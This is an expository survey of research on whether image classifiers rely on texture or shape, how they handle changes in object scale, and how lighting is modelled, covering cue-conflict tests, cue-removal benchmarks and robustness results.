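Even if BagNet can do a task, another network may do it without using local features. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*. Each image contained one large outline made of three to nine straight lines, surrounded by shorter open lines as distractors. The task was to say whether the large outline was closed. For people, this seems to require following the line all the way round.

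A ResNet-50 trained to distinguish closed outlines from open ones reached 99.95% accuracy. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches, which cannot follow a line across the image, still came close to 90% because the images unintentionally contained a local cue. Every line in the distractors was at least 32 pixels long, so a loose end on a very short line nearly always came from an open outline, and a single patch was enough to detect one.

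Funke and colleagues then changed the distractors so that they often contained short lines as well. BagNet failed on the new images, but ResNet-50 still did well, so it cannot have depended heavily on the same clue. However, ResNet-50's accuracy dropped almost to chance when the lines were a different width or colour, so its success on the new images does not show that it had learned what "closed" means.

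The same caution applies to ImageNet. BagNet's 86% accuracy shows that a classifier can reach at least that level using only small image regions, but finding out whether another network relies on them requires testing that network directly.

### The cue-conflict test

The claim that classifiers rely on texture is known mainly from a test that Geirhos and colleagues designed. They combined photographs of objects with photographs of textures using style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface detail of another while keeping the first image's main contours. One resulting image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50 classified it as an Indian elephant.

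The full set has 1,280 images in 16 everyday categories. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. Four CNNs classified the same images. Geirhos and colleagues set aside all answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture and computed:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

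| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

In one control experiment, the researchers told new participants to ignore shape and click on the texture, but the participants still mostly chose the shape. In another, the researchers cut object silhouettes out of texture photographs and put them on a white background. People again relied on shape, and the CNNs' texture bias was weaker.

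Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet to test whether texture bias is inherent to CNNs. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface detail no longer gives a clue to the label. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached only 10.0% top-5 accuracy when trained and tested on this set, against 70.0% when trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet reached 79.0% on it, and its shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose from 22% to 81%. The same architecture can therefore learn to rely mainly on texture or mainly on shape, depending on its training images.

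### Three objections to the test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute what the cue-conflict images measure. They first object that the "texture" in these images also contains colour and small shapes. Some of the source pictures support this objection. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues used photographs of many copies side by side, so the bottle texture is a picture of bottles. They did this deliberately, because they define a texture by its uniform statistics and accept that it may contain local shapes. But a network that classifies an image with this texture as "bottle" may be recognising the outline of a bottle.

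The second objection is that style transfer covers the whole image with texture, including the background, while the shape appears only once. An earlier experiment in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) supports this. It replaced the background of the cue-conflict images with white and then restored it in steps. ResNet-50's texture preference rose linearly as the background returned. It also rose with the size of the object. Doubling an object's width doubles the length of its outline but quadruples the area that the texture covers.

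Finally, Burgert and colleagues point out that the participants clicked on icons, which are silhouettes, so they may have matched one outline with another. The control with changed instructions does not rule this out, because those participants also chose from icons.

A shape bias of 22% therefore does not measure how much ResNet-50 depends on texture, although none of this shows that the networks ignore it.

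### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues proposed to remove one cue and see how much accuracy remains. They chose 50 photographs in each of 16 categories, mostly those that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence, and made four altered versions of each:

- The 3 × 3 shuffle cuts the image into nine tiles and rearranges them, which breaks up the object's whole outline (global shape).
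- The 6 × 6 shuffle does the same with 36 tiles and also breaks up the contours of the object's parts (local shape).
- A smoothing filter evens out texture but leaves strong edges in place.
- The last version is in greyscale.

Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and chose from written category names instead of icons. A network's answer counted as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5. Retained accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

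| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 keeps 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture is removed, but only 28% when shuffling breaks up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs of this kind rely mainly on local shape. The same network with a modern training recipe keeps 62% after shuffling, about as much as the ViT, so the weakness is not inherent in the architecture. EfficientNet, a newer model, has the same weakness and keeps only 24%. The CLIP-type model keeps almost the same share as people.

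The probability threshold accounts for part of the differences. If the category with the highest probability counts as the answer, the standard ResNet-50 scores 36% on the 6 × 6 shuffle instead of 28%. ConvNeXtV2, a CNN from 2023, goes from 65% to 75%, which is also close to the human figure.

A larger problem is that the alterations are not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape each one leaves, on a scale where the original image scores 1. Smoothing leaves a texture score of 0.52, about half the original, while the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves a shape score of 0.18. Comparing 80% with 28% therefore means comparing a partial removal of texture with a nearly complete removal of shape.

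The result also depends on the task. Telling a dog from a truck takes less fine detail than telling one breed of dog from another. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average retained accuracy was 62% after smoothing and 24% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. Corn, zebras and stone walls were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

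It is also unclear which claim the 6 × 6 shuffle tests, because a network that ignores arrangement altogether could still fail when the cuts run through its local features. The tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel window fits inside one in only 25 of roughly 1,370 possible positions, and nearly every patch that a 33-pixel BagNet uses would straddle a cut. The 3 × 3 shuffle leaves about a third of the windows whole. The standard ResNet-50's 83% on that version suggests that it needs the overall layout very little. But this doesn't show that the network makes no use of layout, because other cues can take the place of a missing one. People keep 96.5% on the same version, and they do use an object's outline.

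For the same reason, the 2018 and 2025 results for ResNet-50 are consistent. The network usually classifies by texture when texture and shape indicate different categories, but if texture is only weakened, it can still recognize most of the 16 categories from the remaining contours.

In a second removal test, removing texture lowered accuracy more than removing shape, the opposite of the first result. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, removed texture with a process that spreads colour along edges but hardly across them, run for more than 16,000 steps. To remove shape, they divided the image into 32 irregular cells and filled each with a random piece of the same image. ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, scored 33% on the images without texture and 85% on the shuffled ones, again with 16 categories. The other test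 used a similar number of pieces, 36 tiles, so the size of the pieces does not explain the reversal. The much heavier smoothing probably explains the low score on the images without texture. The high score on the shuffled images could have several causes, because the tests used different networks, differently shaped pieces and different ways of filling them.

Researchers have not agreed on how strongly to remove each cue, so a ranking of cues depends on the pair of alterations used as much as on the network. Comparing networks under the same alteration is safer. In both studies, some newer models performed well with either cue removed. ConvNeXt L, a large modern CNN, scored 84% without texture and 97% on shuffled images in the test by Heinert and colleagues.

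Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no filter can completely isolate shape from texture, and that cutting an image into tiles adds straight edges that may themselves confuse a network. They also note that some training methods produce images resembling the altered test images, for example by blanking out squares. Part of the advantage of modern training may therefore come from familiarity with altered images. In the human tests, people saw each image only briefly and chose from a short list of categories.

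### Medical and satellite images

The same removal tests give different results outside everyday photography. Burgert and colleagues trained separate ResNet-50s from scratch on five medical and five satellite collections. They rescaled the scores so that 0 stands for guessing and 1 for accuracy on the unaltered images, because the collections have different numbers of classes.

Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the medical sets. This makes sense for stained tissue and skin lesions, where colour helps with diagnosis. Chest X-rays were an exception because they contain no colour. Smoothing the texture reduced performance moderately on tissue and blood-cell images, but had little effect on retina and skin images.

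On all five satellite sets, smoothing greatly reduced accuracy, while shuffling reduced it less than it did on everyday photographs. Many of the classes, such as farmland or housing, are patterns that cover the whole image and have no outline. Removing colour also lowered accuracy noticeably.

All these experiments used the same architecture, but the ranking of the cues changed with the images. A statement such as "CNNs rely on local shape" therefore needs to include the image domain it applies to.

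### REFINED-BIAS, a benchmark from 2026

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both approaches. They argue that the removal test by Burgert and colleagues does not fully account for low-level texture and still relies on ratios. They focus their criticism on the cue-conflict test, whose images they found hard even for people to recognise. They asked 88 participants to name the shape or the texture in such images and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures.

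They also object to the formula for shape bias because it gives the same score, 80%, to a network that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right and to one that gets 80% and 20% right. An increase in shape bias may therefore mean only that a network has become worse at identifying textures. The results also depend on which labels the test allows. When the test restricted CNNs to its own categories, they named the shape in 20% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 30%, on average. With all the ImageNet labels available, the figures were 4% and 21%.

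Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, keeps shape and texture separate. It has 6,000 images in 20 categories, of which ten, such as clocks and hourglasses, have a distinctive shape and ten, such as strawberries and brain coral, have a distinctive texture. A processing pipeline extracts only the shape or only the texture, and people check the results. Agreement between participants rose to 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures.

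To score a network, Kim and colleagues rank all its labels and note the position r of the correct one. Sensitivity to shape is the average of 1/r over the N shape images:

shape sensitivity = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

If the correct label comes first for one image, second for another and hundredth for a third, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. Texture sensitivity is the same average taken over the texture images. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

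By this measure, the texture preference of a standard ResNet-50 is 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The new figure is consistent with Burgert and colleagues' conclusion that the network has no strong texture bias. But the two benchmarks measure different things. No image in REFINED-BIAS contains conflicting cues, and the shapes and textures come from different categories. A value of 0.49 means that ResNet-50 ranks the correct label about as highly for shapes, such as the outline of an hourglass, as for textures, such as the surface of a strawberry. It does not show which cue the network would favor if the two conflicted in one image.

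Kim and colleagues selected the categories because shape or texture identifies them well, so the results may not apply to objects that can only be identified using both. They add that their shape images may not capture an object's three-dimensional form, and that the textures can still give some impression of shape.

### Whether shape bias predicts robustness

Noise, rain and snow easily disturb surface detail, while outlines tend to survive. Geirhos and colleagues therefore expected networks with a stronger shape bias to be more robust, and their own results are often quoted in support. They include scores on ImageNet-C, measured by mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better:

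| Training of ResNet-50 | Ordinary accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.6% | 69.3 |

The network trained only on stylised images has a strong shape bias of 81%, yet its mCE is no better than the standard network's. Its corruption error on brightness changes is much higher, at 79.0 against 56.6, mostly because it already makes more errors on clean images (40% against 24%). Multiplying the corruption errors by AlexNet's average error of 56.5% turns them back into error rates of about 45% and 32%. Changing the brightness therefore added about 5 points to the shape-biased network's error and 8 points to the standard network's.

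Training on both sets clearly improved robustness, with hardly any loss of ordinary accuracy, but shape bias may not have caused the improvement. Stylised images also add variety to the training set, and Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work in which stylisation improved robustness independently of shape bias.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested the link on a larger scale. They collected 48 networks trained with different methods but without extra labelled data. All used the ResNet-50 architecture, so differences in architecture could not produce a false correlation. They compared each network's shape bias on the cue-conflict images with its accuracy on several groups of test sets.

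Across all 48 networks, the only consistent pattern was that those with a stronger shape bias had lower accuracy on ordinary images. For networks without adversarial training, shape bias did not correlate significantly with robustness to corruptions and naturally difficult images. It correlated moderately with accuracy on sketches, paintings and stylised photographs, as expected for pictures that lack the usual textures. Gavrikov and Keuper also cite an earlier training method that raised shape bias without improving robustness to common corruptions.

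Among networks trained on adversarial perturbations, by contrast, accuracy first rose with shape bias and then fell. Resistance to attack was highest at a shape bias of about 0.5. However, the most resistant networks had all been trained to resist attack, so the training may account for both their resistance and their shape bias. The measured effect of this training on shape preference also seems to depend on the images used. Adversarial training seems to increase shape preference greatly on the cue-conflict images, but Kim and colleagues found no significant change with their own REFINED-BIAS images.

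The two benchmarks even give opposite relationships between shape preference and ordinary accuracy. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, accuracy falls as shape preference on the cue-conflict images rises. On REFINED-BIAS, accuracy rises with shape preference, as well as with sensitivity to either cue. Kim and colleagues compared cue use only with ordinary accuracy, so their study does not support the claim about robustness.

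Heinert and colleagues had more success with a different predictor. Let Q_S be a network's accuracy on images without texture, Q_T its accuracy on shuffled images and Q_O its accuracy on the originals. Their measure is the average accuracy that remains when one of the cues is missing:

R = (Q_S + Q_T) / (2 · Q_O)

Across 43 networks, including CNNs, transformers and CLIP-type models, R predicted robustness to image corruptions better than cue-conflict shape bias did. The corruptions were low contrast, noise, phase noise and the removal of either fine or coarse detail, so the comparison does not cover small or partly hidden objects.

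Among the CNNs, RegNetY has a higher shape bias than ConvNeXt L (0.46 against 0.35), but ConvNeXt L has a slightly higher R (0.91 against 0.90) and was more robust, with an average score of 0.78 against 0.71. DPN92, an older CNN with an R of only 0.59, scored 0.59 for robustness. It reached 75% on the shuffled images but only 41% without texture.

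## Changes in scale

The labelled object is large in most ImageNet photographs. In *An Analysis of Scale Invariance in Object Detection*, Singh and Davis (2017) found that the median object size relative to the whole image was 0.554 in ImageNet and 0.106 in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes used to train object detectors. These are linear sizes, so a typical COCO object covers about 1% of the picture's area. A classifier trained on ImageNet therefore has few small objects to learn from. It also has no counterpart to the step in SIFT that chooses a patch size for each spot in the image, so most of its tolerance to scale has to come from training.

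### Distance, size in the frame and resolution

When a camera moves away from a sign, the sign takes up less of the frame and the image records less detail of it. The pinhole model of a camera gives its width in the image:

pixels = focal length × width / distance

The focal length here is in pixels. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, note that most cameras have a field of view between 40° and 60°, which makes the focal length roughly equal to the width of a square image. A focal length of 1,000 pixels therefore suits a picture about 1,000 pixels wide. For a stop sign 0.75 m across:

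at 25 m: 1,000 × 0.75 / 25 = 30 pixels

at 75 m: 1,000 × 0.75 / 75 = 10 pixels

Many classifiers accept only images of 224 × 224 pixels, so a program has to shrink the photograph first. If it shrinks the full width from 1,000 pixels to 224, the sign is about 7 pixels wide at 25 m and 2 pixels wide at 75 m. A failure at 2 pixels would be caused by the resizing rather than the network. The tester can avoid this by cropping a 224 × 224 region around the sign from the original, which keeps the sign 10 pixels wide at 75 m.

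Tests of scale alter the images in several ways, and few of them imitate a change of distance:

| Change | Object's share of the frame | Detail on the object | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the camera away | Falls | Falls | More comes into view |
| Shrinking the image and enlarging it again | Stays the same | Falls | Loses detail too |
| Cropping the image and enlarging the rest | Rises | Stays the same, or rises if the original had pixels to spare | Partly disappears |
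| Shrinking the image and placing it on a black canvas | Falls | Falls | Gains a black border |

Singh and Davis shrank ImageNet photographs to between 48 and 128 pixels, then enlarged them to 224. A ResNet-101 trained on ordinary 224-pixel images was less accurate on photographs that had been shrunk more. A second network, built for small images and trained on them, was much more accurate. The best results came from the original ResNet-101 after further training on the re-enlarged images. That training could not restore the detail lost in shrinking, so part of the original drop in accuracy must have occurred because the network had not been trained on blurry images.

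### Subsampling and aliasing

A CNN shrinks its feature maps in several steps, often by keeping only every second position. Unless the map is blurred first, fine detail turns into false coarse patterns, an effect called aliasing. Blurring before such a step is standard in signal processing, but most CNNs don't do it.

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, illustrates the consequences with max-pooling, which takes the larger of two neighbouring values and then moves on by two positions:

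0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 → 0 1 0 1

Max-pooling the repeating input 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 in pairs gives 0 1 0 1, but shifting the input by one position changes the output to 1 1 1 1. Max-pooling has two steps. The first takes the larger of two neighbouring values at every position, which gives 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1. The second keeps every second value, which gives 0 1 0 1 or 1 1 1 1, depending on where the count starts. Zhang inserted a blur between the two steps, replacing each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The outputs become 0.5 1 0.5 1 and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75. They still differ, but both average 0.75, whereas the averages without the blur were 0.5 and 1.

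ResNet-50 and many other CNNs average their last feature map over all positions before choosing a label. Azulay and Weiss (2018) prove in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that shifting the image doesn't change this average if the map contains no detail too fine for its sample spacing to capture. The argument extends to small changes of size, since enlarging an object slightly moves each of its parts by a slightly different distance.

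Azulay and Weiss measured how often a one-pixel change altered a network's label. They shrank 1,000 ImageNet photographs to a shorter side of 100 pixels, placed them on a black canvas, and either moved them by one pixel or enlarged them from 100 to 101 pixels. People cannot see the difference, but the more modern CNNs changed their label up to about 30% of the time. With photographs close to the usual input size, the figure was about 10%. The rate also depends on the copy of the network. When photographs were shifted on the black canvas, a ResNet-50 from one software package changed its label in 20% of cases and one from another package in 29%.

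Blurring helps less than the theory suggests. With progressively stronger blurs, Zhang's ResNet-50 gave the same label to two shifted copies of an image 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points more often, and its ordinary accuracy rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points. When Azulay and Weiss tested such networks on small photographs, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time. They trace this to the nonlinear steps between the filters. In their example, blurring and subsampling the same signal at two positions gives 0 4 4 0 and 1 6 1 0, which both add up to 8. If the next step passes on only values above 5, the totals become 0 and 6, so the output again depends on position.

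Aliasing cannot be the whole explanation, because the same network is stable on some images and unstable on others. Azulay and Weiss scored each test photograph by its similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical photographs, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time. Nearly all the ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers, for instance, are centred close-ups of the face, so a network can fit them perfectly without learning what a terrier looks like from a distance.

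### Patches that stay the same size

A vision transformer with 16-pixel patches divides a 224 × 224 image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches and turns each one into a single list of numbers before combining information across patches. At 75 m, the stop sign is 10 pixels wide and covers at most 100 of the 256 pixels in a patch, so its colour and lettering go into the same list as the sky or hedge around it. The sign fits inside one patch in only 7 of 16 horizontal positions and 7 of 16 vertical ones, or 19% of all placements, and is otherwise split between patches. At 25 m, it is 30 pixels wide and usually overlaps three patches in each direction.

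Enlarging the image before dividing it spreads the sign over more patches and brings it closer to the sizes the network was trained on, but it adds no detail and requires more computation.

### Objects look larger in training than in testing

Standard training practice adds a mismatch of its own. In training, a program cuts a random rectangle out of each photograph, with anything from 8% to 100% of its area, and resizes it to 224 × 224. In testing, it resizes the whole photograph to a shorter side of 256 pixels and cuts 224 × 224 out of the middle. Let σ be the side of the training rectangle as a fraction of the photograph's side. For a square photograph and a square cut-out:

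object size in testing / object size in training = σ × 256 / 224

A rectangle with a quarter of the area has σ = 0.5, so the object looks 0.57 times as large in testing as in training. Touvron and colleagues calculate an average ratio of about 0.80 and a minimum of about a third.

If this mismatch lowers accuracy, then enlarging the test images should help. Touvron and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels the same test photographs at different sizes:

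| Width of the test image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 29.4% |
| 128 pixels | 65.4% |
| 224 pixels | 77.0% |
| 256 pixels | 78.0% |
| 288 pixels | 78.4% |
| 320 pixels | 78.3% |
| 384 pixels | 77.7% |
| 448 pixels | 76.6% |

The best test size, 288 pixels, is 1.29 times the training size, close to the factor of 1.25 that would cancel the average mismatch. The extra detail in larger images cannot be the only reason for the gain, because accuracy falls again beyond 288 pixels. Touvron and colleagues also report that training at 160 pixels works better than training at 224 when the test images are 224 pixels.

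The 29.4% score at 64 pixels reflects a shift in the final layer's inputs as well as lost detail and smaller objects. The last map of ResNet-50 shrinks from 7 × 7 positions to 2 × 2, so each average covers only four values. The share of averages that equal zero rises from 0.5% to 29.8%, and the final layer receives values unlike those it was trained on. To correct for this shift, Touvron and colleagues briefly retrained the last layers at the test resolution. Their best ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels reached 79.8% on 320-pixel images.

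### Why class averages hide the effect of size

An early analysis of the ImageNet competitions of 2012 to 2014 seemed to show that object size hardly matters for classification. For each of the 1,000 classes, it compared the best accuracy of any entry with the average share of the image that the objects cover. The correlation was only 0.14, compared with about 0.4 in the tasks that also required a program to locate the objects.

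Object size can strongly affect accuracy within each class even when average object size and accuracy are only weakly correlated across classes. For example, if a classifier recognises 95% of large objects and 65% of small ones in every class, and each class has equal numbers of both, every class scores 80%. Accuracy then shows no correlation with average object size across classes, although it is 30 percentage points lower for small objects than for large ones within each class.

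Real classes differ in average object size, from 1.5% of the image for swimming trunks to 85.6% for spider webs, but they also differ in other ways that affect accuracy. The hardest classes, which the analysis describes as metallic and see-through objects, included hooks and water bottles. Small objects may appear against backgrounds that help identify them, such as a pool around swimming trunks. In 121 classes the best accuracy was already 100%, so size could make no difference to accuracy among them.

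### Size as one of five factors in rendered images

Measuring the effect directly requires images of the same object at different sizes. Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) made such images for *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, using 3D models of 50 objects from each of 54 classes. They placed the objects in front of photographs of sky, water, cities, homes and grass, and varied the size, position, pose, lighting colour and background. Each of these five factors had a usual value, such as an upright pose. The set has about 7 million images, some with one factor changed and others with two or all five.

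They tested 11 pretrained networks, including CNNs, vision transformers and a CLIP-type model, in two ways. In linear evaluation, they trained only a new final decision rule on the rendered images. In fine-tuning, they trained the whole network further. In both cases the training images showed the objects at the usual values, and the test used objects that the networks had not seen. The table gives the average accuracy gap in percentage points when one factor changed:

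| Factor | Linear evaluation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | −42.0 | −50.0 |
| Background | −26.2 | −22.1 |
| Size | −22.7 | −20.2 |
| Position | −5.8 | −6.4 |
| Lighting colour | −2.1 | −3.2 |

After fine-tuning, changes in size lowered average accuracy from 82.7% to 62.5%. Using fixed patches did not put transformers at an obvious disadvantage. Among networks pretrained on standard ImageNet, accuracy fell by 17.0 points for the fine-tuned ViT and 20.6 for ResNet-50, and the drops were almost equal in linear evaluation. However, the experiment did not vary patch size.

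Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the networks coped with changes in position and lighting colour because ordinary training already imitates them by shifting and recolouring images. Random cropping changes the size of an object, but it enlarges the background by the same factor. In their test the background stayed fixed, which is closer to what a driver sees on a road. A stop sign looks a third as wide from 75 m away as it does from 25 m, but a building one kilometre behind it looks only about 5% narrower.

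More pretraining data helped somewhat. In four pairs of fine-tuned networks, those pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet with 14 million images had an average gap for size of about −18 points, against −21 for those pretrained on the standard 1.2 million. The ViT was an exception, with a slightly wider gap after the larger pretraining. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested two CLIP-type models without training them on the rendered images. Changes in size lowered accuracy from 30.1% to 18.4% for the model trained on 400 million captioned images, and from 31.9% to 18.2% for the model trained on 2 billion. These gaps are smaller than those of the fine-tuned networks only because the CLIP-type models started with much lower accuracy. They retained 0.61 and 0.57 of it, against an average of 0.76 for the fine-tuned networks.

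All these networks date from 2022 or earlier, so the figures do not measure the gap for current vision encoders.

### How much training variation closed the gap

The obvious remedy is to train on objects of different sizes. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned the networks again and let a growing share of the training objects appear at many sizes, while the rest kept the usual one. Averaging their results over the 11 networks gives:

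| Training objects shown at many sizes | Accuracy at the usual size | Accuracy at varied sizes | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 62.5% | −20 |
| 5% | 87.5% | 43.5% | −44 |
| 50% | 82.7% | 70.2% | −12 |
| 95% | 75.5% | 75.9% | 0 |

The gap closed completely at 95% because, compared with no variation, accuracy at varied sizes rose by 13 points and accuracy at the usual size fell by 7. A developer who looked only at the gap would miss the loss at the usual size. The figures for the usual size are also rough. Most are multiples of 1/54, which suggests that each network's score rests on one test image per class.

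When 5% of the objects varied, accuracy at varied sizes was 19 points lower than when none varied. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the networks learned the few varying objects too specifically.

Ibrahim and colleagues next varied object size in only half of the classes, and for only half of the objects in each. At varied sizes, the fine-tuned networks were on average 48 points less accurate on the remaining classes than on the classes with variation. Of the remaining classes, only those very similar to a class with variation did better, and the most dissimilar did worst. They measured similarity by how close the class names are in a language model's word representations, which is only a rough guide to how alike the objects look.

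They did not test why the variation failed to carry over. One explanation, which fits the one-pixel experiments, is that a network may learn what trucks look like at many sizes without learning a general rule for resizing. That would help it recognize vans but not teapots at different sizes. Azulay and Weiss similarly found, in small-scale experiments on shifts, that extra training variation helped mainly on images altered in the same way. Another explanation is that size had become a clue to the label. If only half of the classes ever appear small in training, a network can reduce its training error by assigning every small object to that half. Most small teapots would then be labeled as one of the classes with variation, which a tester could check by sorting the errors.

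### Errors that disappear with a different framing

A classifier may recognise an object perfectly well and still mislabel a photograph in which the object is too small or off-centre. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, tried to find out how often this happens. They resized each test photograph to 36 different scales, from 10 to 1,024 pixels, and cut a 224 × 224 crop around each of nine points, which made 324 versions. They counted a photograph as solvable if a network labelled at least one version correctly. They also repeated the count with only the 36 most useful versions. On ImageNet the results were:

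| Network | Standard crop | Any of 36 | Any of 324 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.1% | 3.6% | 32.4% |
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 94.5% | 96.8% |
| ViT with 32-pixel patches | 75.8% | 95.1% | 97.2% |
| CLIP ViT | 75.0% | 94.2% | 96.8% |

Even guessing would often succeed with 324 attempts, so the column for 36 is more informative. There, AlexNet beats the standard score of every newer network in the table. Its measurements were good enough to identify many objects that it mislabelled in the standard crop, so the framing caused those errors rather than an inability to recognise the class.

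But the scores are upper bounds, because only someone who knows the correct label can tell which crop to trust. A photograph of a pug in a kitchen might give "toaster", "plate" and "pug" in three crops. Taesiri and colleagues also tried zooming without the labels, using a method that adjusts a network slightly for each test image until its answers on 16 random crops become more confident on average. This raised ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 77.5% on ImageNet and from 35.9% to 38.9% on ObjectNet. These gains are a small part of what perfect framing would allow.

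Enlarging the centre of the image had a bigger effect on ImageNet-A, where it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from under 1% to 14.6%. Some of this gain arises because the images were selected for ResNet-50's failures, and almost any change of framing would correct some of them. The ViT's rise from 9.6% to 24.7% is better evidence because the ViT played no part in the selection. Part of the difficulty of ImageNet-A therefore comes from small objects in cluttered scenes. However, zooming in did not improve the CLIP-type model, and drawings and other abstract images benefited most from zooming out. *Impact of Scaled Image on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Hu and Shi, 2022) found that cropping and enlarging ordinary ImageNet photographs lowered the accuracy of older CNNs by 10 to 13 points at the strongest setting, partly because the crop removed some of the object.

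Taesiri and colleagues suggest that newer classifiers may have improved largely by learning where to zoom, but their own results indicate that this probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. On ImageNet-A, with the best of 36 crops, AlexNet reached 31%, the ViT 68% and the CLIP-type model 97%, while guessing would reach 18%. All three models had a choice of crops, so the remaining differences probably come from how well they recognise what is in the crop.

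To build ImageNet-Hard, the benchmark that gave the paper its name, Taesiri and colleagues collected photographs from ImageNet and related test sets that the CLIP-type model mislabelled in all 324 versions. After removing images with doubtful labels they kept 10,980, though they estimate that 14.7% of the labels are still wrong. ResNet-50 scored 14.7% and the ViT 18.5%. The CLIP-type model scored 1.9%, as expected, since the images were chosen from its errors. The best score, 39.0%, came from a large CNN that takes images of 800 × 800 pixels. Its higher resolution may have helped, but it also differs from the other networks in size and training. Artificially sharpening the photographs and then shrinking them to each network's usual input size slightly lowered accuracy. Because one strong model had already mislabelled every image at every zoom setting, a low score on ImageNet-Hard mostly reflects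 problems other than scale, such as unusual forms and poses or confusion between related classes.

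## Changes in lighting

At night, less light reaches a stop sign, headlights replace the sky as the main source, and the camera adjusts its settings to compensate. Most lighting tests cover only some of these changes, and a classifier can perform well under one of them and fail badly under another.

### What "lighting" can mean

A simplified camera model gives the value of a pixel x as:

I(x) = clip(g · [t · E(x) · R(x) + n(x)])

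E(x) is the light that falls on the surface, and R(x) is the share of it that the surface reflects towards the camera. The exposure t grows with the time the shutter stays open and with the size of the lens opening. The sensor adds random noise n(x). The gain g, which photographers set as the ISO value, multiplies the total. "Clip" rounds the result to a whole number and replaces anything above 255, the highest value in an ordinary image file, with 255. Four different changes then count as lighting:

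- Intensity: E changes by the same factor everywhere.
- Colour: E changes by a different factor in each of the red, green and blue channels.
- Direction: E changes by different amounts at different points, and falls close to zero inside a cast shadow.
- Exposure and noise: the camera changes t or g, which also changes how much of the image is noise.

A lighting change that multiplies every pixel value by the same factor is easy to handle, and SIFT cancels it by normalising gradients. Clipping makes the change harder to correct. At a gain of 4, pixel values of 80 and 120 become 320 and 480, and the camera stores both as 255. Dividing by 4 afterwards turns both into 64, so the edge between them can't be recovered from those two pixels. Darkening does less damage. At a gain of 0.1, the same values become 8 and 12, which still differ, although all values from 75 to 84 become 8.

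Noise matters most in low light. The number of photons a pixel collects varies randomly by about its square root, so a count of 10,000 varies by about 100, or 1%, while a count of 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. Raising the gain brightens a dark image but also amplifies the noise. The camera can instead keep the shutter open longer, which blurs moving objects, or open the lens wider, which leaves less of the scene in focus.

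Noise of 10% hides a fabric pattern whose threads differ in brightness by 5%, but hardly affects the border between white letters and a dark red sign. The tests below do not show whether noise affects networks that rely on texture more than other networks, because none of the tests also removed texture or shape.

### Solid toys under six lightings

*Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting* (LeCun, Huang and Bottou, 2004) reports an early experiment with controlled lighting, which produced the NORB images. They show 50 toys from five categories: animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars. Each toy had a single colour, so a classifier could not use surface patterns to identify its category. Two cameras photographed every toy from 36 directions and 9 heights under 6 lighting conditions, which makes 50 × 36 × 9 × 6 × 2 = 194,400 images.

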